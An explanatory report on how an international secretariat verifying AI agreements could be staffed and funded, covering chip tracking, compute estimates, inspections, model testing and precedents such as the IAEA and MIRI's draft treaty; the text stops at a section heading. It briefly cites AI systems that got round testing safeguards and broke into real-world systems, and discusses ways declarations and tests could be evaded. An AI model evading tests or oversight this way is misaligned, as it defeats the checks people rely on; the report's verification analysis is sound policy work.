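# Staffing and Funding an International AI Verification Secretariat

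## What an AI verification secretariat would do and what it needs

An AI verification secretariat is the permanent staff that an international agreement on artificial intelligence would need to check whether its members follow it. The staff would collect data, inspect sites and report which states comply. No such body exists as of December 2026, though about twenty governments have asked United Nations members to consider one.

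Proposals differ on what the agreement should forbid. Some would cap the computation used to train any one model. Others would halt the training of more capable models, as in a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Still others would let development continue as long as models pass certain tests. Verification usually starts with the hardware because it is easier to track than software, which anyone can copy in seconds and carry out on a disk. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in halls that use as much electricity as a town, and very few companies can make the chips.

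A state declares what it has and how it uses it, and the secretariat checks the declaration against evidence the state does not control. The secretariat also has to look for anything the state left out, which is much harder. Nuclear inspectors call these two aims correctness and completeness, and both apply to the four tasks below.

### Tracking chips from factory to data centre

Nvidia and a few other firms design most of the advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Assemblers then mount the chips in servers, which go to cloud companies, resellers and governments in many countries.

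A secretariat could register every chip by serial number as it leaves the factory and require each later owner to report sales, moves and breakages. Inspectors would then calculate how many chips a data centre should have, which is the opening stock plus arrivals, minus departures and scrapped chips, and compare that figure with a physical count. Nuclear inspectors do the same for uranium and plutonium, but their records and measurements rarely match exactly because material sticks in pipes and every measurement has an error. Chips come in whole units, so the operator would have to explain any that were missing.

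Inspectors could check a hall of 100,000 chips by reading the serial numbers of a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing or fake, a random sample of *n* chips has about a (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of including none of them. With 1% missing (1,000 chips), a sample of 300 would fail to reveal the gap about 5% of the time. With 0.1% missing, it would fail about 74% of the time, but 100 missing chips are a much smaller concern. Sampling from the register cannot detect chips that were never entered in it, such as those from a secret production line.

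The task requires accountants to design and audit the ledger, and chip engineers to detect relabelled processors and judge whether a processor's identity mark resists tampering.

### Checking how operators use the chips

A data centre that holds exactly the chips on its list may still be breaking the agreement, since the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. Where the rule is a cap on training, inspectors need an estimate of the computation in a run:

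computation = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40% of peak for 30 days, perform about 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Most fleets mix several generations of chips, so analysts express their total computing capacity as a number of H100s, called H100-equivalents.

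The operator would declare its training runs, and the secretariat would check the declaration against physical signs such as network traffic. Thousands of chips that train a single model exchange updates constantly, while chips that serve customers mostly work in small groups. Traffic is probably weaker evidence than it used to be, because a large part of current training is reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces answers and receives scores for them, which can look a lot like ordinary service to customers from outside the building. Inspectors could also take a saved copy of the model from partway through a declared run, repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether they arrive at the next saved copy. The match will rarely be perfect, because parallel hardware adds numbers in varying order and rounds differently each time, so somebody has to decide whether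 a mismatch comes from rounding or a false declaration.

Engineers with experience of distributed training (splitting one training run across many machines) would have to make these judgements. They would need to work alongside computer security specialists. A company will not want foreign officials to see its code or its model's weights (the model's learned numbers), so the measuring equipment must report only the agreed quantities. The host has to trust that the equipment is not a spying tool, and the secretariat needs confidence that the host has not tampered with it.

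### Inspecting sites

Some checks have to be done in person. Inspectors would count racks, check seals and cameras, trace cables to see whether a cluster connects to anything undeclared, read logs and question the operators. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspect site, and an AI agreement might copy that rule.

A secretariat would also need to find suspect sites. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and 10,000 of them need roughly 10 to 15 megawatts, including servers and cooling. A load that size shows up in grid records, and the cooling plant is visible in satellite images. Many ordinary factories use as much power, though, so this evidence can give a secretariat reason to ask about a site but seldom establishes what the site is used for. The work requires electrical and data-centre engineers, image analysts, security specialists, and inspectors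 who speak the host's language and can work with a reluctant host in tense conditions.

### Testing models

If the agreement limits what a model may be able to do, someone has to measure its abilities, which specialists call model evaluation. The evaluators need access to the model, preferably without its safety filters, because a refusal to answer can hide an ability. They give it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and keep refining its instructions and tools until its results stop improving. A careless test makes a model look weaker than it is, which would help a developer that is cheating. The evaluators also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. They can do this by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two sets of weights, if they have access to both.

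Model evaluation is a new field. Evaluators need a background in machine learning, and they need help from biologists, chemists and security researchers to write tasks that help gauge real danger.

### Existing verification bodies, their money and their staff

Three organizations already do comparable work for other technologies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, uses a system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors audit records and visit reactors, fuel plants and storage sites.

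The test-ban treaty organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, watches for nuclear explosions with a worldwide network of stations that pick up tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, so the organization is still formally a preparatory commission and cannot yet carry out on-site inspections.

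The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began work in The Hague in 1997. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of its members' declared chemical weapons, which ended in 2023. They still visit civilian chemical plants. The OPCW relies on outside laboratories to analyse samples.

Chip tracking most resembles the IAEA's accounting, remote monitoring of data centres the CTBTO's network, and visits to private companies the OPCW's industry inspections. Model testing has no good parallel among the three, because developers regularly find out what their models can do only after training them, whereas chemists can say what a nerve agent does.

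All three bodies draw on the same kinds of funding. Each member state is legally bound to pay a share of the regular budget, called its assessed contribution. The shares follow an agreed scale based mostly on national income, so a state with 5% on the scale owes 5 million of a 100 million regular budget. Donors can also make voluntary payments, called extrabudgetary contributions, and can stop them at any time. These are often for a purpose the donor chooses, such as a new laboratory or a training course.

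The organization hires and pays most inspectors under contract, and they answer to it. Others are on secondment, which means a government lends them to the organization and usually keeps paying them. Secondment is a quick way to get a rare specialist, but the specialist normally goes back to work for that government afterward.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The closest thing to an official request for an AI verification body is an appeal that Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched in September 2026. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined it at publication, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent cases of AI systems that got round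 testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing of frontier models, the most capable ones, before deployment, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

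By the time the Dutch government released the statement a day later, the list of signatories had grown to leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

The text commits its signatories only to explore creating an institution, and a body that "enables" verification might only write the methods that national agencies then apply. The text also includes nothing about staff or funding. A bigger weakness is that the US and China did not sign. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and the two countries also pay the most into the UN system. Among the signatories, the Netherlands probably has the most practical influence over the industry, through ASML.

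The US and China both stayed out. The US saw no need for global controls, while China did not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, The Irish Times reported in late September in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At a UN dialogue on AI in July, Secretary-General António Guterres had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to a co-chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript.

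China has meanwhile founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, and Guterres attended the signing. China says the organization's aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. This is a forum's mandate, which gives no right to enter a data centre or test a model, and it is too broad to determine who will work for the organization or pay for it. The signing shows that a treaty-based AI body can attract members quickly when membership requires little of them.

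Two initiatives in November brought in some of the governments that had stayed out of the September appeal. On 9 November the UK, France and Japan joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone in signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and the developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control. The declaration lists verification as an urgent priority but leaves oversight to "competent national authorities" and independent third-party evaluators. The signatories also commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but leave open whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it would cover. CeSIA, a French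 AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

Then on 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The third guardrail is the closest to verification, but it provides for checks on developers, whereas an arms-control inspectorate checks states. Burnham proposed no new international body to carry out these checks. He offered other countries the expertise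 of the AI Security Institute, the British government's model-testing organization, which is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement also included £500 million in new national funding for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

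Governments have begun to agree that outsiders should check frontier AI, but not on who would employ those outsiders. That question and the question of who would fund the secretariat organize what follows. The experts could be international civil servants, specialists on loan from governments, or staff of national institutes and outside laboratories. Many people with the right skills now work for the companies they would have to inspect. States could fund the secretariat through mandatory or voluntary contributions, or the industry could fund it through a charge on chips or computation. A funder that can withhold money may also be able to stop an inspection.

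## Views on who should employ the inspectors

Whoever employs the inspectors can choose them, dismiss them and read their findings first. Published proposals would give these powers to an international organization, to the US and Chinese governments, or to the national institutes that already test AI models. Most proposals combine these options to some degree, and they disagree mainly about whose confidence the inspectors most need.

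### A career international civil service

UN bodies hire most of their professional staff individually, and those people work for the organization rather than for their home country. This principle dates from the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 100 forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to "seek or receive instructions" from any government or other outside authority, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, giving most weight to efficiency, competence and integrity, and then to recruiting from as many countries as possible.

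Article VII of the IAEA Statute applies the same principle to the nuclear agency and forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job. It also requires the Agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. The secretariat still has about 2,560 employees from over 125 countries, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* (2021). Only one of its six departments handles safeguards.

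This independence has limits, because Article VII also puts the Director General under the control of the Board of Governors, which consists of member states. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, said in an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that the Director General and the secretariat have to be impartial and look impartial, yet member states fund the Agency and instruct the Director General. The rule probably protects an inspector's judgement of what happened at a site more than it protects the Agency's choice of priorities.

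After more than two years of research on the IAEA, Findlay (2012) argued in *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* that a standing agency with nearly universal membership has a role that no state or group of states can match, however powerful. The argument applies fairly directly to AI. If American inspectors reported that a Chinese data centre had broken the rules, China would reject the finding and many other governments would not know whom to believe. These governments would find it harder to dismiss the same report from a staff drawn from a hundred countries.

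Findlay also valued the Agency's independence from the nuclear industry. The IAEA promotes nuclear power as well as policing it, but Findlay found that the potential conflict of interest had not materialized, citing David Fischer's judgement that staff had not tempered safeguards out of concern for the industry. Fischer was a former senior IAEA official, so his view is partly an insider's. Findlay suggested that the Agency's much-criticized separation of its departments may have helped, because the people who promote reactors do not supervise the people who inspect them. An AI secretariat would find independence harder to maintain, since many of its recruits would come from the companies they inspect and might hope to return.

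Some verification work needs a central staff more than the rest. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Krawec rates each tool on how hard it would be to build, whether it needs several governments to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start, but takes no side on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI".

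A public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments scores high on feasibility because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers scores in the middle. Hardware inventories, in which a data centre lists every chip and server it holds, score low because they require a central authority that can compel companies to file the lists and can keep the lists confidential. Most verification plans are built on these inventories, which need a secretariat more than the other tools do.

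Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to cross-checking. The Agency compares a state's declarations with measurements by Agency inspectors, and compares both with other information, such as open sources and tips from other governments. Each analyst covers a set of countries. Software collects new items about those countries twice a day, and the analyst confirms or discards each item and corrects its labels. This favours long-serving staff, since someone who has read a country's declarations for six years is more likely to notice an odd one.

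Findlay criticized the IAEA for inadequate personnel policies and a decline in human resources, according to the Belfer Center's summary of his study, *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog*. The decline followed years of zero real growth, meaning the agency's budget rose only with inflation.

### Inspectors who answer to the main powers

The United States and China may not want their security to depend on reports from officials they do not control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from MIRI designed around that problem. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The members of an Executive Council, initially just the US and China, would govern the treaty by consensus and pay for it.

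A secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body sits under the Council. It has divisions for chip tracking, chip use, research controls, information consolidation, technical reviews, administration and finance, and legal compliance. The Council appoints the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them at any time. Each Council member can veto the body's decisions. The article that creates the body has no equivalent of the IAEA's ban on outside instructions.

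The two powers' control is clearest in the rules for training a model. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and leaves those below 10^22 alone. For anything in between, the process goes like this:

1. The host government reports the run to the Technical Body before it starts, with all the code and data and an estimate of the computation.
2. The Technical Body's staff examine the material, either at the site or through a secure system.
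3. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the facility, check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list.
4. Both inspectors have to approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, and neither may take data or storage devices away.
5. During the run, the Technical Body can request saved copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

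The lower threshold is so low that 16 H100 chips would reach it in about a week, Scher and colleagues calculate, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab owns. A university group in Lyon or Nairobi could therefore need an American and a Chinese official on site before starting a one-week run. The Technical Body could exempt some work, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and the treaty's limits on research would reduce the number of runs. Even so, the two governments would have to find many inspectors who can read training code and station them around the world.

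Both powers would also place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI labs, and interview researchers. The Technical Body would have to give both powers everything it received or produced, unfiltered. Each power would then reach its own conclusion with help from its intelligence services.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for this duplication. They expect both governments to insist on their own analysis, whatever an international body concludes, and two independent efforts provide a backup if one misses something. Each power also gives up little autonomy and can continue its existing intelligence work unchanged. They argue that a secretariat with spying abilities good enough to reassure the powers would be unprecedented and probably unnecessary, because states already have strong reasons to watch for a rival's secret project.

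The precedent for rivals inspecting each other comes from nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the START treaties on long-range weapons made each side responsible for checking the other. INF inspections continued for thirteen years. Inspectors stationed outside former missile plants could weigh departing vehicles big enough to carry a missile and x-ray some of them. START I led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. This record is good evidence that bitter rivals can tolerate each other's inspectors.

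The Cold War precedent is weaker evidence for the kind of access MIRI wants. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the INF monitors at the factory gates could not go inside the plants. An inspector who reads training code would see some of a company's most valuable secrets while working for the government of that company's foreign competitors. The Cold War treaties were also reciprocal, whereas most members of an AI treaty would host American and Chinese inspectors without a matching right to approve training runs in the US or China. The Council could admit more states, but the draft leaves that to negotiation.

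The process for short-notice inspections is also weak. Any member could request an inspection, but the Council would have to agree by consensus, so the US and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The Technical Body would choose the inspection team from lists agreed in advance, but the inspected state would also have to approve the team's members. The treaty would therefore rely heavily on espionage to monitor the two countries that matter most.

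Supporters of national inspectors can still point out that the major powers decide what happens after a violation. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examined how the IAEA and the OPCW handled suspected cheating. IAEA inspectors found that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations, and the sanctions that followed led to a deal, which the US abandoned in 2018. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 over chemical weapons, but tougher measures failed in the Security Council, where Syria had Russia's support. If enforcement depends on a few governments, it might help if their own inspectors saw the evidence first-hand. The Syrian case suggests that this would not always be enough, because Russia was protecting an ally and a report from a Russian inspector seems unlikely to have changed its vote.

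### A small hub built on national institutes

A secretariat could also start with very few inspectors. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposed an International AI Agency that would grow in five phases from the work of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

In the first phase, which Belfield expected in 2025, the institutes would test a new generation of models for their own governments. They would then share data, test some models together and exchange staff. Each might specialize, with one studying the inner workings of models and another measuring how much models help an amateur biologist. In the third phase, governments would use the international AI summits to turn the institutes' common practices into standards. A permanent summit secretariat would replace the separate ones supplied by each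 host government, giving the summits continuity.

Monitoring would begin only in the fourth phase and would not be intrusive at first. Staff would check whether companies had published what they promised and compare these publications with regulations and the institutes' findings. Later they would try out cryptographic methods for reporting how operators use their chips without revealing the content of the computation. Data-centre inspections would come last. Belfield would limit them to the largest clusters and perhaps to randomly chosen chips or racks, where inspectors would look for signs of tampering with the remote monitors.

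Under the plan, the institutes would keep their experts and the hub would coordinate them, which avoids building a large staff before anyone has agreed what it should do. Belfield thinks companies would welcome this, because they do not want to give a dozen governments slightly different information or go through a dozen versions of the same test. The plan also fits what governments have been willing to sign, since the Paris Declaration keeps oversight at the national level.

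Belfield defends the slow pace by pointing to the IAEA, whose early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its members did not agree on a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, some thirteen years after its founding. But most of that time was spent waiting for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the model agreement put into practice. The treaty entered into force only in 1970, and states settled the agreement's text about a year later. An AI agreement signed in a crisis might need inspectors much sooner, and a hub still working on common standards would have few to send.

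Employing the experts nationally also fails to solve the problem of trust, because an institute's staff work for one government. Allies can probably accept each other's test results, but an American official has little reason to accept a Chinese institute's assurance about a Chinese model. Belfield thought an agency of US allies without China was more likely, given the general antagonism with China, its objections to chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could do useful work on Western models but could not verify a halt that depended on China.

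The proposals differ less on what to do now. Krawec recommends starting a research initiative on verification inside an existing organization, such as the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, before trying to create a treaty body. MIRI's *Summary* describes early stages in which the US and China share limited information and jointly test verification methods before they agree to binding limits. People who favor very different secretariats could support both steps.

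### Facts that could settle the disagreement

The dispute is partly about values, such as how much sovereignty a state should give up, but much of it depends on facts that the records of other organizations can help establish.

A career service is little use if an international body cannot pay enough to attract and keep the best people. Goldschmidt (2010), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, warned of an "incipient crisis in staffing" at the agency, which had to compete with private employers for technical specialists. The IAEA offered new staff three-year contracts, which it could extend to five or seven years and only occasionally beyond that. Goldschmidt wanted it to reconsider this rotation policy and its salaries. AI companies pay far more than the nuclear industry, so the problem would probably be worse for an AI secretariat.

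Inspectors' loyalty is harder to measure, because reporting to their own governments is part of the job in MIRI's plan but would be a serious breach in a civil service. The UN tried both arrangements in its searches for banned weapons in Iraq. The first commission relied mainly on experts whom governments lent and paid, while its successor hired its inspectors as UN employees.

The proposals also leave very different amounts of time for training. MIRI's draft gives states 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to move their larger chip clusters into declared facilities, under international supervision. Belfield's phases could take years. If a good machine-learning engineer needs a year to become a competent inspector, MIRI's timetable requires somebody to train the inspectors before the treaty exists.

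The size of the secretariat depends on how much of the testing can happen elsewhere. Somebody has to go to the data centre to read serial numbers and trace cables, but model evaluators could work from a national institute or a certified laboratory, as the chemists who analyse samples for the OPCW do, if developers give them enough access and other governments trust their results.

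## Views on who should pay

Funders can limit a secretariat without telling inspectors what to write, because they decide how many inspectors it can afford. Under the published proposals, the money would come from all member states, the leading AI powers, private donors or the AI industry. Several proposals combine these sources.

### All members pay by an agreed scale

The IAEA and the CTBTO derive their members' assessed contributions from the scale that the United Nations uses for its own costs, which rests on each country's capacity to pay. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) fixes the rates for 2025 to 2027. The method works roughly like this:

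1. Statisticians calculate each country's share of world national income, using averages over three and six years, and make an allowance for foreign debt.
2. A country whose income per head is below the world average gets a discount equal to 80% of the gap. If its income per head is half the average, the method counts only 60% of its national income, and richer countries make up the difference.
3. No country pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%.

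The United States pays the maximum of 22%. China pays 20.004%, Japan 6.930% and Germany 5.692%.

The IAEA has slightly different members from the UN, and its largest payer covers 25% of the budget, so everyone else's rate has to come down a little. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) shows the calculation. It sets aside the largest payer and the 21 members at the 0.001% minimum, then shrinks the remaining UN rates until the total is 100%. For Germany this gives:

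5.692% × (100 − 25.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22.021) = 5.692% × 0.962 = 5.475%

The Agency proposed to collect about €439 million from its members for 2026, counting a dollar as a euro. Germany's share comes to about €24 million, including €9.4 million for safeguards. Its actual bill is probably a little higher, because some richer members cover a safeguards discount for poorer ones. A member at the minimum rate owes about €4,000.

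Article XIV of the IAEA Statute treats the cost of inspections as an administrative expense, which all members share, minus anything the Agency can recover under individual safeguards agreements. Members that receive materials, equipment or services from the Agency pay charges for them. The Statute does not explain the distinction, but the reason is probably that equipment benefits the country that receives it, whereas an inspection mostly benefits that country's neighbours. If states had to pay for their own inspections, they could also reduce the number of inspections by withholding payment.

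The best argument for a universal scale in an AI agreement is that every state gains if nobody is secretly training a forbidden model. If every state pays, none can claim that the inspectors work only for their funders. The IAEA's members approve its budget by a two-thirds majority, so no single government can block it.

Critics reply that governments voting on their own bills tend to keep them low. According to Findlay's *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (2016), the IAEA's regular budget had zero real growth for thirty years, with only occasional exceptions. Demand for the Agency's work meanwhile kept rising. Findlay found that the lack of growth reduced staffing and seriously affected the Agency's infrastructure and its ability to adopt modern technical tools. An AI secretariat would suffer sooner, since its equipment and methods would go out of date much faster than a nuclear inspector's.

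Members also disagree about what is fair. Findlay criticized the discount on safeguards contributions, known as shielding, because it let large beneficiaries such as China pay less than their fair share. The IAEA has since phased most of it out, and the last group of shielded members was due to pay 88% of its normal rate towards safeguards in 2026. At the UN, some members of the committee that prepares the scale wanted income per head to count for more, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024). An AI agreement would add another complaint, because national income does not closely track which countries have the chips. The United Arab Emirates has ambitious plans for AI data centres but pays only 0.574% of the UN budget.

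### The leading AI powers pay

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would pay the whole bill. Under Article III, the Council also sets the scale that divides the bill among its members.

Scher and colleagues do not defend this clause separately, but they argue that an agreement can adapt faster if few parties have to approve changes. That seems true of budgets too, since two governments that badly want an inspectorate could fund it within weeks, while a conference of 180 members might take a year or more. Other states could join without paying, which should make them more willing to accept inspections. The two paying governments also have the most advanced AI industries and the most to fear from each other's AI development.

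The obvious weakness of splitting the cost between two powers is that either can stop paying. Suppose the secretariat costs $200 million a year and each power pays half. Offices, secure networks and core staff cost $80 million however many inspections there are, which leaves $120 million for field work. If one power stops paying, only $20 million remains for field work, and the number of inspections falls by five-sixths. A reserve of $50 million would delay the cuts by six months.

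Under the IAEA's scale, the same secretariat would lose a quarter of its income if the United States defaulted, but it could still pay for 58% of its field work. It could probably survive this serious cut for a year or two. If China defaulted too, the secretariat would lose about 44% of its income, so even a universal scale leaves it heavily dependent on the two countries.

If one of the two rival powers stopped paying, the other could cover the whole bill. But it would then be funding all the inspections of its rival, and the rival would have an easy excuse to reject the results.

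The Council would struggle to fix the budget in any other way. It needs consensus to change the scale or adopt a new budget, and presumably to admit another paying member, so the government that caused the shortfall could block all of these. That government would also keep its veto over the Technical Body's decisions. An IAEA member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions, unless the General Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. The same penalty would hardly work in a council of two, because it would leave the other member in sole charge.

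Supporters of the clause can rightly answer that either power could wreck the treaty anyway, by using its veto or leaving, but those are open political acts that a government has to defend. A legislature, by contrast, can hold up a payment for months in a dispute about something else, and inspections would shrink without anyone having decided to end them.

The draft contains some protection against this. The Technical Body has to approve every transfer of AI chips, so if the staff who process the approvals were laid off, legitimate chip sales would stall. American chip companies would then have a strong reason to lobby their government to pay. Each power would also keep its own intelligence agencies, which do much of the verification in MIRI's plan and do not depend on the common budget.

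### Foundations pay first

Governments may take years to agree on any scale of contributions. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposed that private donors start without them. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper. Anamitra Deb worked for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization.

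They asked for a gift in the tens of millions of dollars, enough to employ 50 to 60 experts in one place for three years. At $30 million, that comes to about $180,000 a year for each expert, including travel and premises. The institution would help governments draft compatible AI laws, test a system for licensing and registering AI models, and develop ways to detect harms. Within three years, the United Nations could take it over.

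The case for philanthropic funding is that a foundation can make a grant in months and does not have to wait for a rival to move first. Harris and Deb think philanthropy is perhaps the only realistic source of early money, because hostile states are competing and few countries want to restrain themselves before others do.

Supporters of private funding cite two precedents. The media owner Ted Turner pledged $1 billion to the UN in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. The Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–2019, second only to the $893 million from the United States. These gifts show that international bodies will accept private money on a large scale. Neither gift paid for inspectors, though, and a government is much more likely to welcome vaccines from a private donor than inspections funded by one.

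The main objection to philanthropic funding is that donors acquire influence. Harris and Deb concede that philanthropic wealth is "never apolitical" and want checks on the power of anyone who funds the institution. The UN tried to limit Turner's influence by having its own officials govern how the money was used, through a fund with an advisory board chaired by the Deputy Secretary-General. A similar arrangement could control how an AI institution spent a gift, but the donor would still be free to stop giving.

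Donor governments cause similar problems. Some have insisted on smaller IAEA budgets while paying voluntarily for the programmes they consider vital, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, published by APLN, a network that works on nuclear risks in the Asia-Pacific. This can give them disproportionate influence over the Agency's priorities. Findlay likewise found that voluntary funding and experts on loan fill gaps but distort planning.

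For AI, the nationality of the donors would matter as well. Many of the largest technology fortunes are American, and China would have reason to distrust an inspectorate that American foundations had created. The problem is much smaller if donors pay only for preparation, such as designing a chip register or writing a training course, and leave inspections to a state-funded body. Harris and Deb's institution would be suited to the preparatory work, since it would have no right to enter anyone's data centre.

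### The industry pays

The argument for charging AI companies comes from environmental policy. Under the polluter-pays principle, which the OECD countries adopted in 1972, a factory should bear the cost of preventing and controlling its pollution. Otherwise the factory keeps the profit while the public pays for the damage or the clean-up, and the factory pollutes more than it would if it paid the full cost.

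Under this principle, companies that build dangerous AI systems should pay for the inspectors, because they profit from the models and nobody would need inspectors if the models were harmless. A charge that grew with computation would also make the largest projects somewhat more expensive, and the money would come from companies rather than from a health or aid budget.

The "polluter pays" principle fits verification less well than it fits factory pollution. A secretariat checks states as well as companies, and a secret military data centre may be more dangerous than any commercial one. Its owner will not report it and pay a charge, so honest companies would pay for the search for dishonest operators. That may still be reasonable, since honest companies also benefit when their rivals cannot cheat.

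In *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, Christoph (2024) gives companies a large role in funding the IAIGO but does not have them pay for all of it. The proposal, written for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, describes a treaty body that would enforce a moratorium on unauthorized artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above human level across many fields.

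Under the proposal, member states would pay 70% of the cost of core operations, which include salaries and routine monitoring. The rest would come from partnerships with companies and from an endowment. A separate fund would pay for the global system to track computing power. Major AI powers and leading technology companies would contribute equally to this fund, with some help from research grants and licence fees. Elsewhere, Christoph divides the initial operating budget into 60% from states, 25% from private partnerships and 15% from development institutions.

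Christoph would also apply the polluter-pays idea to states' own contributions, through a formula based on national income and AI development capacity. If the two counted equally, a country with 20% of world income and 60% of AI capacity would owe 40%. This answers the complaint that income is a poor guide to who has the chips, but it also gives every state a second reason to hide chips, because declaring fewer would lower its bill. UN statisticians can estimate national income without inspections, but data on AI capacity would have to come largely from the declarations the secretariat is supposed to check.

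Opponents of industry funding worry most about regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. Christoph acknowledges the danger and proposes rotating oversight staff, strict conflict-of-interest rules and an independent watchdog with members from civil society. But the plan also has some features that make capture likely. Companies that help pay for inspectors through a Corporate Partnership Fund would see draft governance frameworks before the public does, and private-sector leaders, possibly from the same companies, would sit on the Executive Council and vote on enforcement.

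Under a compulsory levy, a company would owe the money whatever it thought of the inspectors, and it would get nothing special in return. A voluntary funder, by contrast, can stop paying after an unwelcome report. However, states would probably have to collect the levy, and they could withhold the money from the secretariat.

### What the choice depends on

Some potential funders could not afford the secretariat. Harris and Deb estimated that US foundations gave at least $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That third comes to roughly $17 million a year, a tenth of what the IAEA planned to spend on safeguards in 2026. Foundations giving at that rate could support a few dozen experts, but probably not a worldwide inspectorate. For large states, even the IAEA's level of spending would be minor, so their objections are more likely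 to be about control than cost.

Assessed contributions are a reliable source of funds only if members regularly pay them. By the end of August 2026, the United States had paid the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) nothing that year and owed it $156 million plus €102 million, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). If large members often do this, a legal duty to pay offers less security than supporters of a universal scale suppose, and relying on a council of two payers looks reckless.

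Industry funding has to be steady and give companies no influence over the secretariat. A levy on new chips would raise a lot of money during a boom, but a treaty that halted AI development could cut chip sales sharply just as inspections began. A levy on installed computing capacity should provide steadier revenue. Whether the companies that pay gain influence depends largely on who sets the rate and who approves the budget. The international bodies already funded by industry charges have had to decide both.

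## What nuclear safeguards and the test-ban monitoring network cost

The IAEA mostly pays people to visit nuclear sites and analyse what they find, while the CTBTO's largest job is maintaining a worldwide network of sensors. An AI secretariat would have to do some of each, so both budgets are useful guides to what it might cost.

### Nuclear safeguards

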